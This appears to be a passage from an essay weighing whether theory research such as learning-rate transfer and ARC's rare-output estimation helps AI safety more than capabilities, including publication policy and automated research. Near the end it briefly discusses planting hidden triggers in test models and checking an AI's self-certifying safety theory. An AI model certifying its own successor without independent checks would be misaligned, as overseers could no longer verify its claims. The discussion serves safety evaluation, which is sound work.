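Learning-rate transfer fits Imbue's argument fairly well, because a published rule helps smaller developers more than the largest companies, which can afford to run their own learning-rate searches. The benefit for safety is less clear, because the rule also lets more groups train strong models. The case for publishing rare-output estimation is stronger, because outsiders have to be able to check a claim that a catastrophe is very unlikely, and ARC needs other researchers to find methods that work on deeper networks.

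A second position is to favour work whose safety gain outweighs its capability gain. Comparing the two requires an estimate of what would have happened without the work. Suppose a result has a 5% chance of advancing safety by a year and is certain to advance capabilities by a month. The expected safety gain is 0.6 months, so the work looks harmful if a month of safety progress is worth as much as a month of capability progress. If developers would soon have found the result themselves, and it really advances capabilities by only a week, the work looks beneficial. Both the 5% and the estimate of what developers would have done without the work are guesses, and the answer largely depends on them.

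Learning-rate transfer does poorly by this standard because its capability gain is documented and its safety benefit is only indirect. It might help safety researchers train small models that better represent large ones, but matching learning rates do not guarantee matching features or objectives. However, developers can now fit a learning-rate rule by experiment, so further theory on this narrow question would probably add little to capabilities.

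Rare-output estimation seems to have a better ratio of safety to capabilities benefits, since it estimates the probability of a specified catastrophe. But that ratio could change if the research succeeds. An algorithm that calculated a trained network's average loss with less compute than sampling could also reduce the compute needed for training. In ARC's one small training experiment, training on the calculated loss was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, so this capabilities benefit doesn't exist yet, and neither does the safety benefit for trained models. A grant-maker would have to consider both as consequences of the same breakthrough. A method that worked only for rare events would advance capabilities less than one that could estimate any average.

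A third option is to restrict publication. This would achieve little for learning-rate transfer now, because the most useful part may amount to changing one layer's learning rate, which is easy to rediscover and hard to keep secret. Secrecy would also have prevented outsiders from finding the weaknesses in the original explanation. For rare outputs, the case for withholding particular findings is stronger than the case for withholding the method. If researchers found an input that triggered dangerous behaviour in a deployed model, they could tell the developer first and publish after a fix, as security researchers do with software flaws.

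Some developers of singular learning theory doubt that anyone can separate safety methods from capability methods. They argued in 2025 that both now use essentially the same deep learning and differ mainly in the choice of training data, so they want a theory of how data shapes learning. They acknowledge that progress on such a theory would not guarantee safety and would put more pressure on other safety work, but they think it may be necessary if current methods fail to control what models learn.

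The claim that this research advances capabilities along with safety describes training well. A learning rate that suits training on helpful answers will often suit training on answers that help with cyberattacks too, and μP has no setting that favours one over the other. A theory that predicted which data makes models honest would probably also help developers find data that makes them better at coding. The claim is less convincing for evaluation. An estimate of how often a model does something catastrophic can give developers a reason to delay its release without making it more capable. The same estimator could measure rare failures in mathematics, so the choice of which failure to measure matters as much as the algorithm.

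### When AI systems do more of the research

AI systems that do much of the research could produce useful theory sooner, but they would probably make the fastest progress on problems where an experiment can score each attempt with little compute. Learning-rate transfer is such a problem, because a system can propose a rule, train small models and compare their losses. Estimates of rare outputs can also be scored this way on random networks, as long as sampling can provide the right answer. Sampling can't provide it when an event in a trained model is too rare. For a theory of objectives, researchers have not yet agreed on what quantity to measure. Automation could therefore widen the gap between capabilities and safety unless people first build good tests for safety research.

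Capability gains could also feed back into research faster. Suppose a 10% gain in training efficiency helps AI researchers find a further 5%, which leads to another 2.5%, and so on. The gains would add up to nearly 20%. If each gain instead led to another of equal size, the total would keep growing until something else limited it. So the small savings from theory so far are a poor guide to theory's effect in a laboratory where models improve their own training. However, automated researchers might find the same rules by running many experiments, so less of the gain would depend on theory.

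Restrictions on publication would be less effective in this situation, because an AI system inside a company could rediscover an unpublished rule. The company might not publish the rule either. In that case, public theory would help outside researchers and regulators keep up, but it would not slow the company.

Simon and colleagues expect breakthroughs to come from human scientists working with AI, and they argue that oversight will need some people who understand the theory unless society trusts AI systems to oversee themselves. The Alignment Forum reviewer finds this their weakest reply to sceptics, largely because the reviewer disagrees with them about how useful the present work is. But the argument for human understanding doesn't depend on theory being useful for training today. If an AI system proposes a theory that certifies its successor as safe, people need a way to check the theory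 without relying on the system's own claims.

A theory can make such a check easier if people can test its predictions on models the system has not seen. For rare-output estimation, they could plant triggers of known frequency in test models and ask for estimates before revealing where the triggers are. A proof would also help if its assumptions hold for the network in question.
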